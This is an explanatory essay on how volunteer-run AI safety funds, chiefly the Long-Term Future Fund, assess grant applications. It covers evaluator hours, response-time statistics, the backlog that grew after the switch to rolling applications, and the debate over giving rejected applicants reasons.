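# Evaluator capacity, response times and feedback to applicants at volunteer-run AI safety funds

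## How a volunteer-run fund decides on an application

Small AI safety funds give grants, typically of a few thousand to a few hundred thousand dollars, to people trying to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. A grant might cover a researcher's living costs for six months, computing time, a workshop, or the first year of a new organisation. Many of these funds grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where money and careers do the most good. Several have relied on evaluators who read applications for a few hours a week alongside another job.

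The best-documented volunteer-run fund is the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants, mostly for AI safety, from 2017 until August 2026. Its managers then announced in *Closing the LTFF* that they were stepping back, and EA Funds, the organisation that housed the LTFF, launched a successor with a full-time team. EA Funds also houses the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which has a part-time set-up similar to the LTFF's and pays for events, fundraising and other work meant to multiply the effect of other people's projects. Two larger funders work in the same field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, using software that combines several evaluators' judgements. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest AI safety funder.

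### Who gives and who applies

The LTFF's money came from individual donors and from Open Philanthropy, which provided about 45% of it in 2022, according to *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*. Open Philanthropy also covered the running costs of EA Funds, around $700,000 a year for four funds, according to *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) by Caleb Parikh (posting as calebp), who led EA Funds. In 2023 the two organisations decided to become more independent of each other. For six months, Open Philanthropy would give two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund, instead of making a fixed grant.

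The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) reports that the fund received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023 and funded 263 of them, with an average grant of about $34,600. The grants included $1,500 for one person to attend a Biological Weapons Convention meeting in Geneva, $24,000 for another person's six-month research stipend, and $195,000 to start a new organisation studying the inner workings of AI models. Most grantees were individuals or very small teams, and for many of them the grant was their salary.

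Such people have few other places to go. A university or an established charity can approach a large foundation, but the foundation's staff can't easily read hundreds of requests for $30,000. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), by Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF from 2021 to 2023, calls it the only funder that would consider any kind of project at any time of year. In a public question session, recorded in Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's better applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy, which had no open application for technical AI safety work at the time. One LTFF manager guessed that if all the fund's grantees turned to Open Philanthropy, most would wait many months or get a quick note sending them back to funders like the LTFF. The LTFF was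 raising money that month, so its managers had a reason to stress how much applicants needed it, but the guess seems fair given the size of the grants.

### What "volunteer-run" means

The label "volunteer-run" is loose, though it was literally true in December 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)'s *Long Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything* names five "volunteer Fund Managers", and an old EA Funds help page, *Does any money go to the Centre for Effective Altruism*, told donors that managers took no fee. By 2023 the LTFF offered to pay its managers but only some accepted, according to a comment under Bergal's post by a manager who had recently started to take the money. People who also worked at Open Philanthropy, including Bergal, did their EA Funds work unpaid, calebp noted. The EA Funds hiring page, *We are currently hiring for the following roles*, invites candidates to say whether they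 want paid work, voluntary work or either.

Nearly all the fund managers, paid or not, had another main job. Bergal made grants at Open Philanthropy, Linchuan Zhang was a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, and Oliver Habryka ran Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the web forum LessWrong. Managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week for the fund, and Bergal suspected that the figure was falling. She added in the comments that the fund asked for at least five hours, but that people worked less in practice. In mid-2023 EA Funds had only one full-time employee, Parikh, whom all its funds shared. Because fund managers had no boss in the ordinary sense, it was hard to count on anyone's hours in a given week.

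In Zhang's question session, one manager estimated the LTFF's total capacity at around 1.5 full-time equivalents. At 1,900 hours per full-time year, that is a little over three hours for each of 878 applications, including time for email, meetings, fundraising and public reports.

### One application, from form to payment

Suppose a recent machine learning graduate in mid-2023 wants $40,000 for six months of independent research. She starts with an online form. A guest manager at the EAIF wrote in *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* that the form should take under two hours, and that some successful applicants had spent ten minutes on it. Her application doesn't need much polish. She can submit a half-formed plan, say when she needs an answer, and expect questions, which are useful to her but each add a delay. If her evaluator does fund work on Sunday evenings, a reply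 she sends on Monday may sit for six days.

Next, the fund chair assigns the application to one of the managers. Some applications get a desk rejection, a quick "no" to a request that is out of scope or clearly too weak. This applicant's request moves forward. The chair also tracks deadlines and checks colleagues' decisions, so an application can wait here before any evaluator opens it because the chair is busy with another job.

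The main evaluator, whom the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) called the principal investigator, weighs the likely benefits, the possible harms and the cost, and may write to referees. Evaluators seldom make a formal calculation. In the comments on the LTFF's April 2023 recommendations, one manager guessed that colleagues explicitly estimated impact for 5 to 20% of grants. The evaluator also looks at the budget. A common rule of thumb was to offer about 70% of what the applicant could earn in industry, and the chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the amount.

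The evaluator gives the application a score from −5 to +5. Other managers may add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average clears a threshold called the funding bar. The Long-Term Future Fund set this bar at 2.5 from November 2022 to July 2023 and at 2.9 by August. If one manager gives our graduate 3.5 and a second gives her 2.0, her average of 2.75 would be high enough for a grant in June 2023 but not in August.

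It is less clear how often an application got a second score. In Zhang's September 2023 session, one manager said that "~2-3" people typically rated each application, while another wrote that a single evaluator judged the vast majority and the chair then did a sanity check. Bergal also described one reader plus the chair as the default. These answers are consistent if the first manager was counting the chair, and if more people joined in on large, risky or borderline applications, which a third manager said usually happened. Our graduate's application is close to the bar, so it will probably get a second reader, and the decision will have to wait until that person has time.

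Applicants whose grants were approved on merit did not always get an answer. In the summer of 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was short of money and put on hold about the bottom 40% of grants that had cleared its bar. Some of those applicants didn't know their grants were on hold. One person who had applied at the end of April commented under the fund's recommendations that they had sent two emails over four months and received no reply.

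Approved applications then go through legal checks. EA Funds was legally a project of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States, whose staff did the due diligence and sent the money. They had to make sure that each grant complied with charity law, which can rule out things fund managers might like, such as some lobbying for legislation. Few grants fail at this point. At the ARM Fund, a related fund that LTFF managers set up, almost all approved applications pass, according to its *Our grantmaking process*. The grantee then signs the paperwork and waits for a transfer. Transfers usually went out once a month, though *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* suggests that grantees could get the money sooner if they asked.

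The wait between a grant's approval and its payment can be long. The LTFF listed a $220,000 stipend for the researcher Alexander Turner among its grants of April 2023, but had not paid it when the managers wrote their report, published that August. For January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported $13.0 million in recommended grants and $12.16 million paid. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, reported $6.29 million recommended and $5.36 million paid for the following eleven months. The difference probably reflects both slow paperwork and grants that fell through.

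In October 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) advertised for a full-time chair and described an imaginary day in the job. In it, an applicant emailed three days ago to say that her request is more urgent than she first indicated, but her evaluator is on holiday. The chair reads the evaluator's notes, looks at some of the applicant's work, records a score and puts the application to a vote, all in 40 minutes. The advertisement warned that the schedule assumed "a more competent LTFF than currently exists". Still, the example suggests that the work on an application can take less than an hour, and that nearly all the rest of the response time is spent waiting for someone to be free.

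### How to measure the wait

Response time is the time from submission to decision. Suppose ten people apply on the same day and hear back after 6, 10, 14, 18, 22, 26, 30, 34, 150 and 240 days. The median, the middle of the list, is 24 days. The mean, the total divided by ten, is 55 days, although nobody waited close to 55 days. Without the two slowest cases, the mean would be 20 days. In the LTFF's 2023 figures, the mean was also well above the median. By Bergal's account, the median was 29 days for January 2022 to April 2023, and the mean was 54 days for the fund's whole history.

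The median is a guide to how long an applicant will usually wait, but it doesn't show how long the slowest decisions take. In the example, it would be the same even if the two slow cases had taken ten years each. Higher percentiles give a better picture of the long waits. Here the 80th percentile is 34 days, so eight in ten applicants had an answer by then, and the 90th is 150 days.

The average also depends heavily on which applications are included. If the fund calculates it on day 60, two of the ten people are still waiting. The mean is 20 days if the fund leaves them out and 28 if it counts them as closed that day. The true mean, 55 days, is only known six months later. Averages over recent applicants understate waits the most, because nobody who applied in the last 30 days can have waited longer than 30 days. It is less misleading to use applications that are at least three months old,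 give several percentiles, and state what share of those applicants still have no answer.

Withdrawals cause a similar problem. If the slowest applicant gives up on day 90 and takes a job, and the fund records her case as closed on that date, its mean falls from 55 days to 40 even though no applicant got a faster decision. She never got a decision, so her case belongs in a separate count.

Unlike slow cases, desk rejections presumably shorten the median response time, since an obvious "no" takes little time. An applicant with a serious proposal should therefore expect to wait longer than the overall median. Of the 825 applications that Zhang and colleagues counted between May 2023 and March 2024, the fund desk-rejected 153, almost one in five. Leaving these out raises the acceptance rate from 19.3% to 23.7%.

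Comparing funds' response times requires separating targets from measurements and checking which step each fund counts as its response. In June 2021, when the LTFF and EAIF began taking applications at any time, EA Funds aimed to evaluate most of them within 21 days and all of them within 42, but these targets don't show how long evaluations took. The ARM Fund tells applicants about an approval after the legal checks, whereas at Open Philanthropy, according to *How will the GCRCB team evaluate my application?*, the grants team completes due diligence after the funder has decided to make an offer. Two equally quick funds could therefore report response times that differ by the length of the legal work, and neither figure would show when a grantee will be paid.

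### A fast answer, a reliable date and a reason

Applicants who complain about a fund may be missing any of three things, and a fund can supply one without the others.

Our graduate would like a fast answer, because she can't start work or commit to anything else until she has one. If she also has a job offer that expires on 1 September, a reliable date probably matters more to her than speed. She can plan around a fund that always answers on day 50, but not around one with a median of 24 days and a one-in-five chance of taking five months or more, even though the second is usually quicker. More hours of evaluation make decisions faster, but a reliable date requires someone to be free in a particular week, which people with other jobs find hard to promise. Reminders don't solve this. The LTFF already had automatic deadline notifications, as a manager pointed out in Zhang's session, and applications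 still ran late.

Reasons for a decision matter most to the applicants a fund turns down. The Long-Term Future Fund admitted in its job advertisement that its managers never seemed to have enough time to give detailed feedback regularly. Scoring makes giving a reason harder. If a graduate misses the bar in August with an average of 2.75, one manager wanted to fund her and the other had doubts, and the two may never have discussed it. Somebody would have to work out the fund's reason before sending it to her.

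## 2017 to mid-2023: how the Long-Term Future Fund's backlog built up

The Long-Term Future Fund was short of evaluators' time before it had many applicants. At first its only manager was Nick Beckstead, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, who had no fixed timetable for making grants. Stanley (2018), in *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently*, found that by January 2018 the fund held $348,167 in unspent donations, which a commenter put at 95% of all it had ever received. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that then ran EA Funds, told Stanley that managers could choose when to give and tended to give large amounts infrequently. Another commenter thought the managers had more important work to do at Open Philanthropy and that the funds needed more people. In July, *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (2018) complained that Beckstead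 had not replied in either of two public threads about the unspent money, although the managers of other funds had.

### Three rounds a year

In autumn 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism replaced Beckstead with a team of five. According to *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*, a team would put more total effort into each grant, know more potential applicants and have more time to explain its decisions in public. The fund would make grants on a fixed schedule, in November, February and June. The announcement described disagreement within a team as plausibly the largest risk of the new arrangement, and did not discuss what would happen if the number of applications grew.

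When Asya Bergal joined in June 2020, the fund still had five managers and three rounds a year. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, she estimates that each round had roughly 50 applications and led to about $450,000 in grants. There were about ten applications per manager, all with the same deadline, so the managers could set aside a few busy weeks and discuss the candidates together. Bergal remembers the fund at that time as a "lively epistemic forum". After each round the managers published a report on their grants, often with detailed reasoning.

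The figure of 50 is a little low for 2020 as a whole. The fund received 211 applications that year, or about 70 per round. Bergal notes that she was describing only the rounds she had access to. The November 2020 round set a record for applications across EA Funds.

With funding rounds, applicants knew when to expect a decision. *Apply to EA Funds now* (2021) listed six deadlines up to October 2022, each with a decision date 26 days later, so someone who applied by 7 March 2021 could expect an answer by 2 April. One reader thanked EA Funds for the calendar because it made planning easier.

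But part of the wait under this system came before the application. Suppose a researcher thought of a project on 8 March, one day after a deadline. The next deadline was 13 June and the next decision date was 9 July, so she would wait 123 days for an answer. If she applied on the day of the deadline, her response time would be only 26 days. For someone whose idea came at a random point in that calendar, the average wait was about 58 days until a deadline and 84 days until a decision. People with urgent requests could ask for a faster evaluation outside the rounds.

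### The switch to rolling applications

The fund was already struggling with its workload when it stopped taking applications in rounds. Applications broke the record again in March 2021, and Jonas_ and SamDeere (2021) called grantmaking capacity "an urgent bottleneck" in *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers*. EA Funds had just considered 66 new candidates for three of its funds and found that the more experienced people typically had less time to offer. Two of the LTFF's five managers, Matt Wage and Helen Toner, had left, and the fund ended the process with three permanent managers. Bergal became chair and, around the same time, accepted a job at Open Philanthropy. EA Funds expected the benefits of her holding both roles to outweigh the downsides.

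Three guest managers joined for the March and April round. The guest system let the fund try people out and hear a wider range of views, but the chair and the EA Funds team had to spend time assessing and training the guests, and the other managers had to check their recommendations before the fund could decide. In a public question session, *Long-Term Future Fund* (2020), one of the managers said that the effort of coordinating more people was the main reason the team had stayed small.

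In mid-2021 Jonas Vollmer, head of EA Funds, announced in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)* that the two funds had stopped using application rounds. People could now apply at any time for amounts from $1,000 to $500,000 or more, and might hear back within a few days if the application was urgent. Bergal had pushed for the change, and she credits the original idea to Ozzie Gooen, one of the three guest managers. The LTFF had four permanent managers and one guest manager to handle applications.

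Bergal guessed in 2023 that rolling applications had been "a pretty big boost to the fund's impact", because they brought in projects that other funders would not have considered. In the comments under Vollmer's announcement, an LTFF grantee said they knew of people who had wanted to apply, found no round open, and moved on to something they thought less valuable. This isn't much evidence, and Bergal was judging her own reform. Still, her guess is plausible, because under the old calendar applicants waited an average of two months before the fund opened their applications, which is a long time for someone choosing between a research project and a job.

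Applicants lost the published decision dates, which EA Funds replaced with general targets only four months after issuing the calendar.

### How fast the fund grew

Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, give monthly averages that show how quickly the work increased. The fund received 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in the first part of 2023. The average for 2020 was about 18. The totals that Bergal and her colleagues published cover different periods, and two of them overlap:

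| Period | Applications | Grants | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | about $1.3M | *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | about $9.1M | *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | about 1,190 (estimated from monthly averages) | 327 paid | $13.0M recommended | Bergal and colleagues |

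The counts in the last two rows are consistent. At 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in 2023, the fund would have received about 870 in the twelve months from March 2022, close to the 878 that Bergal reports. The longer period adds two months at each end, or roughly 320 more applications. Bergal and colleagues give an acceptance rate of 37.4% for the longer period, but 327 grants out of 1,190 applications would be about 27%. They don't state a denominator, but 37.4% would imply about 870 applications, so they may have left out withdrawn or undecided ones.

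Between 2020 and the year to March 2023, applications rose about fourfold and grants almost eightfold. The fund was accepting 30% of applications by then, up from 16%. A grant takes more work than a rejection because someone has to settle the budget, answer the grantee's questions and make sure the payment goes through. Many grantees will also ask for more money later.

The number of managers rose much less, from five in 2020 to nine (four permanent and five guests) in August 2023. At 90 applications a month, each of the nine would have handled about 120 a year, compared with about 42 for each of the five in 2020. If everyone worked five hours a week, the time available per application would have fallen from about six hours to a little over two. Actual hours varied a good deal, so this is only a rough estimate.

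### Response times by 2023

The LTFF's median response time was 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023. Its mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, though Bergal warned that the mean was very unstable. Linch and calebp (2023), in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, also put the median at around four weeks, "with high variance". They wanted to reduce it to about two weeks and answer 95% of applications within four weeks.

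The fund missed its 2021 targets of responding to most applications within 21 days and to all of them within 42. The median response time was 29 days, so fewer than half of applicants heard back within 21 days. The mean was 54 days, so some applicants waited longer than 42.

A few very slow decisions explain most of the difference between the median and the mean. The Long-Term Future Fund described "a long tail of much slower replies" in its October 2023 job advertisement, and Bergal wrote that a small number of applications had taken a very long time. The mean of 54 days could have arisen if nine in ten applicants waited 30 days on average and the rest averaged 270 days. If the slow group was a fifth of all applicants, an average of 150 days would be enough.

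The mean also includes decisions from the years when the fund took applications in rounds, and applicants who applied long before a deadline could wait for months. Those decisions can't explain much of the gap, because the fund received far fewer applications in those years. A commenter asked Bergal for the full distribution and for the response times of accepted applications alone. Those figures would have been more useful to applicants than either average.

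Even with these delays, the typical applicant was probably better off than under rounds. The average wait was 54 days from submitting the form, while the old calendar implied an average of 84 days from when applicants were ready to apply. The first figure is measured, but the second assumes the fund kept to its schedule, so the true difference could be larger. Rolling applications seem to have shortened the average wait but made individual waits much harder to predict. Under both systems, applicants then had to wait for payment, which Vollmer estimated in 2021 typically took another three and a half weeks.

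### Why the fund fell behind

Bergal took "a fair share of the blame" for the delays because she was the person most responsible for running and growing the fund. But she thought the basic problem was that a group of people working part-time, outside their main jobs and without a manager, could not reliably handle this many applications. She described several problems, which made one another worse.

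When the fund ran grant rounds, its managers had three deadlines a year. After it switched to rolling applications, each applicant had a separate deadline, and by 2022 about 17 new applications arrived each week. A person with a demanding job can often set aside two weeks for a grant round, but finding a few hours every week of the year is much harder. Under the rolling system, a manager who had a bad month at work would have several applicants waiting at different stages.

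Nobody had the authority to insist on those hours, and Bergal included herself among the people it was hard to count on.

Managers also kept leaving, generally to spend more time on their other work. Adam Gleave, Evan Hubinger and Becca Kagan served as permanent managers during Bergal's time and left before she did. Of the five managers in place in late 2020, only Bergal and Oliver Habryka were still there in August 2023, and Bergal was about to leave. Each departure made more work for Bergal as chair, because she found that the time she spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its main evaluator had been at the fund.

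As the load grew, the managers stopped reading applications together. By 2023 most applications had one evaluator, and Bergal gave the second opinion on top of her other duties as chair. Spending only 15 minutes on each of the 878 applications would have taken her 220 hours a year, or more than four hours a week, before she evaluated any of her own. Managers generally gave the fund 3 to 10 hours a week, so second opinions alone could use up much of that time. The chair had originally been an ordinary manager who also handed out the applications. Bergal now called the fund a "solitary grantmaking machine" and felt that she was "half-heartedly managing a small team" whose members rarely spoke to each other.

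The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had been a large source of money for the kinds of projects the LTFF supported. Bergal lists three effects on the LTFF. More people applied. Each decision became harder and mattered more, because there was less money in the field and rejected applicants had fewer places to go. At least one fund manager was overwhelmingly busy with the aftermath. A former manager explained in the comments that they had left because their seat on the board of Effective Ventures took up their time after the collapse.

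Decisions became harder partly because the fund raised its funding bar at the end of 2022. Bergal and colleagues calculated that 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have fallen below the new bar. Evaluators could previously have approved such projects with little hesitation, but now they had to work out whether each one met the bar.

I would not put too much of the backlog down to FTX, though.

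Applications had already doubled between late 2021 and 2022, and FTX was still giving money away for most of 2022. After FTX collapsed, applications rose from 69 to 90 a month, a smaller proportional increase. Bergal dated the decline in reliability to the whole of the previous year, "especially" the last eight months of it.

### About 130 open applications at once

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives a rough idea of the backlog's size. Under this law, the average number of open applications equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average wait. If 878 people apply in a year and each waits 54 days on average, they wait a total of 878 × 54 = 47,412 days. Spread over 365 days, that is about 130 people waiting on any given day.

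The 878 applications came in between March 2022 and March 2023, but the 54-day mean wait covers the fund's whole history, so the true number of open applications was higher if waits had become longer by 2022. It would also have been higher in early 2023, when 90 applications a month and the same mean wait imply about 160. The law works best when a queue is roughly stable, and this one was growing. It also requires the mean to cover every application in the count, including desk rejections and withdrawals, and Bergal doesn't specify whether hers did. The law needs the mean because the median ignores how long the slowest cases stay in the queue. Using the median of 29 days would give only 70 open applications.

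The figure of 130 applications is an estimate of the queue's scale. Under rounds, the managers might have had 70 applications to review for a month and then none until the next deadline, but after the rounds ended, the queue never emptied. The chair had to keep track of all 130 applications, although each of the nine managers had a seemingly manageable share of about 14.

Even a small shortage of managers' time makes such a queue grow. Suppose a fund has a backlog of 130 applications and receives 90 more each month, but its managers can decide only 80. After a year, the backlog will be 250, and a new applicant will wait about three months. If the managers then find time to decide 100 a month, it will take another year to get the backlog back to 130. Temporary help can clear a backlog, but it will return unless the fund can keep up with new applications afterwards.

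### Cutting the public write-ups

Bergal stopped requiring detailed public reports on grants because the fund was overwhelmed with applications. A public database replaced them. She hoped that individual managers would still publish their reasoning, but later wrote that, in hindsight, it was obvious this wouldn't happen without her active encouragement.

The reports had been running late since the switch to rolling applications, which removed the natural moment for writing them. In late 2021 a reader asked in a comment on *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)* why the LTFF had published nothing on its grants since April. Vollmer replied that there had been delays and that several funds expected to publish their reports within days or weeks. Another reader saw a balance of about $2.5 million on the fund's web page and wondered whether it had made any grants since April.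 Vollmer answered that the LTFF and the EAIF had made dozens, but that the page didn't subtract unreported grants.

The report after the one for 2021 covered sixteen months. In it, Habryka wrote that he lacked the space and time to explain in depth how a researcher's work had changed his views, even though the grant was for $220,000.

Bergal also let grantees ask the fund to leave them out of public reports, to attract good applicants who wanted privacy. Bergal and colleagues report that 52 grantees, with $1.41 million between them, asked to be left out. That sum was about 11% of the money recommended from January 2022 to April 2023.

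Bergal said that with both changes the fund would contribute less to public knowledge about which projects are worth funding, but would make more good grants. She thought this trade-off was right for the LTFF but saw room for disagreement. A commenter replied that she had left out a third purpose of reporting, raising money. Open Philanthropy's donors still know about the grants it keeps private, but the LTFF took donations from the public, so its private grants were hidden from the people who had paid for them. This seems a strong objection, especially as the fund was about to ask those same donors for several million dollars. Bergal expected the fund to publish reports more often as it did more of its own fundraising.

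### The remedies Bergal considered

Bergal listed several ways to make the fund faster and more reliable:

- hire more fund managers
- hire a full-time chair, or let several senior managers act as second readers for junior ones
- go back to rounds
- turn the fund into a collection of independent regrantors, people who each have their own budget and make grants at their own discretion

She planned to work on hiring in her remaining months and to leave any major restructuring to her successor. In the meantime she changed the application form. For people with urgent requests, the form had said that the fund "may or may not have the capacity" to answer in time. She revised it to say that the fund was low on capacity and to encourage them to apply elsewhere as well. She was also pushing the managers to prioritize applications that looked especially promising at a quick glance, which would help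 the strongest applicants but make others wait longer.

Hiring was difficult because most suitable people wanted to concentrate on their own work, which was also why managers left. Bergal admitted that she was not a good recruiter for the role because she wasn't convinced that people doing valuable research should take on a second job reading applications. Other managers disagreed.

One alternative was to hire people with more time and less expertise, as the former manager on the Effective Ventures board recommended. Bergal had become less optimistic about this. When a weaker evaluator summarised an application, she couldn't tell whether to trust the summary, so she felt she had to read the whole application herself. Such a manager would add hours at the stage where the fund could most easily find them, but take up more of her time as chair. She acknowledged that somewhat worse decisions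 might be worth accepting if many more applicants got an answer in time, but said she didn't understand the trade-off well.

One commenter suggested that junior staff rate each project's possible harm and that a senior manager review only those above a certain level of risk. Another described a grants programme at the charity SoGive, where junior staff joined calls with applicants and wrote notes for the experts. Senior colleagues there rarely wanted to revive an application that a junior person wanted to reject. Parikh doubted that SoGive's approach would scale. He recalled that SoGive had dealt with 26 applicants, whereas the LTFF had received about 1,000 applications the previous year. But he reported that assistant managers had generally worked out well at the EA Infrastructure Fund, and said he was now keener on creating junior positions if there were also more people to manage them.

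That condition is a reason to appoint a full-time chair. More evaluators would not have helped much while most decisions had to go through one person working a few hours a week. Sharing the second reading among several senior managers could have eased the same problem without a new salary, but the fund had few long-serving managers left.

Regranting would have removed the central queue. Bergal thought people were more willing to do it because a regrantor can choose which projects to look at and when, while an LTFF manager has to work through whatever arrives. Gleave, for example, had left the LTFF but was a regrantor at Manifund, a platform that gives individuals budgets for making grants. But regrantors have no duty to read applications from strangers, and Bergal guessed that the fund would miss a number of good grants that came in through its open form.

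Going back to rounds would have given the managers common deadlines and applicants a date to plan around. But it would not have added evaluation hours, and people who had an idea between rounds would have had to wait for the next one. The LTFF eventually returned to rounds anyway. *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round* (2025) announced that the first new round would close on 15 February 2025.

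## 2021 to 2024: why rejected applicants were rarely told the reason

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) cut back its explanations to rejected applicants for much the same reason that it cut its public reports. One of its managers said in a public exchange that the fund offered applicants one-off feedback. The person asking was surprised, because the fund had written in its rejection email that it received too many applications to do so. The manager then corrected the answer, explaining that requests for feedback had overwhelmed the fund, so it now gave feedback only where a manager was "actively interested in providing it". An applicant's chance of learning the reason therefore depended on who had read the application and whether that person wanted to give feedback.

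The FTX Future Fund, which hoped to give away at least $100 million in 2022, declined to give detailed feedback on the 1,600 or more applications it rejected that year. When people complained, its staff replied that the work would significantly reduce the year's grantmaking. They also argued against hiring someone to do it, saying that early hires shape a young organisation and that the existing team would still have had to supervise the new person's letters.

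*Grantmakers should give more feedback* (2024), written by an applicant who had started an effective altruism group in Romania, reports that the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) gave no feedback by default and a single sentence on request. In 2022 the author went to the fund's office hours at a London conference to ask about a rejection, and found many other people there with the same complaint. EA Funds sent another applicant, a volunteer organiser, a generic rejection email that also asked for feedback on its own service.

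These are individual accounts, and none includes a count of how many applicants were given a reason. But the managers who joined the debate didn't dispute that reasons were rarely given, and they defended the practice.

### Zhang's argument against detailed feedback

Linchuan Zhang, posting as Linch (2022), gave the fullest defence of not giving reasons in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, about four months after he began evaluating applications for the LTFF. He described himself as very much in favour of feedback, and had publicly urged organisations to give more of it to people who narrowly missed out on a job. As a grantmaker, though, he concluded that detailed feedback was rarely worth the time, especially for rejected applicants.

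His argument starts from how unequal grants are. Even before seeing any results, grantmakers expect their best grants to do far more good than those that only just clear the funding bar. One grantmaker Zhang quotes thought the top tenth of grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the bottom tenth. If so, an hour that helps a fund find one more excellent project is worth many hours spent improving a weak proposal until it just clears the bar.

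Zhang wrote that evaluators mostly reject projects within the fund's scope because of the applicant, or because the applicant seems wrong for the project. Evaluators can't do much about either. Someone who submits a badly scoped research plan might make an excellent operations manager, but a grant evaluator has no good way to find that out, and giving careers advice is a different job.

Zhang also doubted that quick advice changes much. To redirect somebody's plans, an adviser has to understand them properly and follow up over several calls, and even then a rejected proposal seldom becomes one of a fund's best grants. A short comment may also do harm. People tend to give a funder's remarks too much weight because the funder has money, and may rebuild a project around a passing thought.

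Zhang argued that busy part-time evaluators would do more good by making more grants, making them faster and attracting better applications, rather than by giving feedback. He said this assumed a competent grantmaker, but he didn't think incompetence would justify giving feedback, since someone with poor judgement about grants would probably give poor advice too.

The premises are plausible, but they rest on grantmakers' impressions. Some were hard to check because funds that rarely explained rejections rarely saw what applicants could do with an explanation. The gap between the best grants and the marginal ones also describes only accepted applications, so it doesn't show how many rejected applicants could have produced a strong proposal after one good conversation. People who had read applications thought there were few. One of them commented under *Grantmakers should give more feedback*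 that most proposals were closer to making no sense at all than to needing one more thing.

By 2023 Zhang was a little more open to giving feedback. Someone asked whether the LTFF sent rejected applicants even a one-paragraph summary of the reason, and he replied that it mostly didn't. He said he would love to give more feedback if the fund had about three times its evaluating capacity. Until then, he ranked many things above giving feedback to everyone, including finding a new chair, deciding faster, having more people read each application, communicating more with the public and giving feedback to the most promising applicants.

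### Anger, lawsuits and confidential reasons

Some funders thought feedback took time mainly because they had to avoid offending the applicant. A commenter under Zhang's post suggested that evaluators tick a box, such as "your application was confusing", when they reject someone. A manager from the EAIF answered that saying such things takes no time but may make the applicant really angry. To avoid that, he said, evaluators have to choose their words carefully and show them to colleagues, which takes time. He later added that an applicant who felt insulted might call the grantmaker an asshole to everyone they met for five years. Zhang once wrote fairly elaborate feedback for an applicant, but someone talked him out of sending it. In retrospect, he thought that was probably right.

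Staff at the FTX Future Fund argued that even if any one feedback letter was unlikely to cause a row on Twitter or a threat to sue, thousands of letters together might well cause one. For example, if one rejected applicant in a thousand reacted that way, a funder that wrote to 1,600 people would have about an 80% chance of at least one such case. The chance would be 46% for 615 rejections, roughly the LTFF's yearly number, and 2% for 20.

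However, nobody knows whether one in a thousand is the right figure. A former interviewer at TripleByte, a company that screened programmers for employers, replied that it had sent feedback to every candidate and that fears of lawsuits and bad publicity had proved much overblown. This is useful evidence from a large operation, but the AI safety community is small, so its evaluators are probably more likely to meet applicants socially soon afterwards than TripleByte's interviewers were.

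Other reasons are hard to put into writing, or the evaluator isn't free to share them. In *Making it easier for decision-makers to give feedback*, an adviser to EA Funds explains that a rejection often comes from several small doubts, none of them decisive. If the adviser mentions one, the applicant may fix it and expect a different answer. A referee's doubt is hard to pass on without revealing who raised it, particularly if the applicant listed only two referees.

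In 2022 a past LTFF grantee who worked on government policy wrote that the fund had told several applicants either that it saw serious risks in their project but couldn't say what they were, or that it wanted to fund them but an anonymous person had vetoed the grant. The grantee was relaying other people's accounts, didn't say exactly how many there were, and also praised the LTFF for being more open than most funders. If the accounts are accurate, these applicants were worse off than people who got no explanation, because they knew someone thought their work was dangerous but couldn't respond to the concern or make the project safer.

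### What the critics got right

*Grantmakers should give more feedback* is mostly about respect. It argues that silence makes people feel their effort was worthless, that some of them then drift away from effective altruism, and that members should have more say in such policies. A commenter complained that it didn't engage with Zhang's core argument, because it put no numbers on the benefits or the costs. That seems fair. Zhang had already agreed that feedback was a basic sign of respect, but thought better grants mattered more. To change his conclusion, critics would need to show that funders lose enough good applicants to outweigh the time saved. The post's evidence for this is a handful of conversations and the story of an organiser in Birmingham who had been turned down for jobs rather than grants.

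Zhang's reasoning in the post applies only to *detailed* feedback, with careful thought and follow-up calls. It can't justify giving no feedback, or only one sentence on request, because a short reason takes much less work. Several people had said the same to the FTX Future Fund's defenders in 2022. One of them, who regularly gave feedback to more than 80 people, was frustrated that the defenders kept arguing against long letters that hardly anybody had asked for.

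Zhang also judged feedback by whether it could turn a rejected proposal into a top grant, which ignores most of the reasons applicants wanted it. Vincent van der Holst, who ran a business meant to raise money for charity, commented that funders in the movement had rejected him about four times without giving a reason, after he had spent about 50 hours on the proposals. He planned to apply again, and wrote that if he had known why he was rejected, he might have applied with something better or not at all, and either would have saved the funders time.

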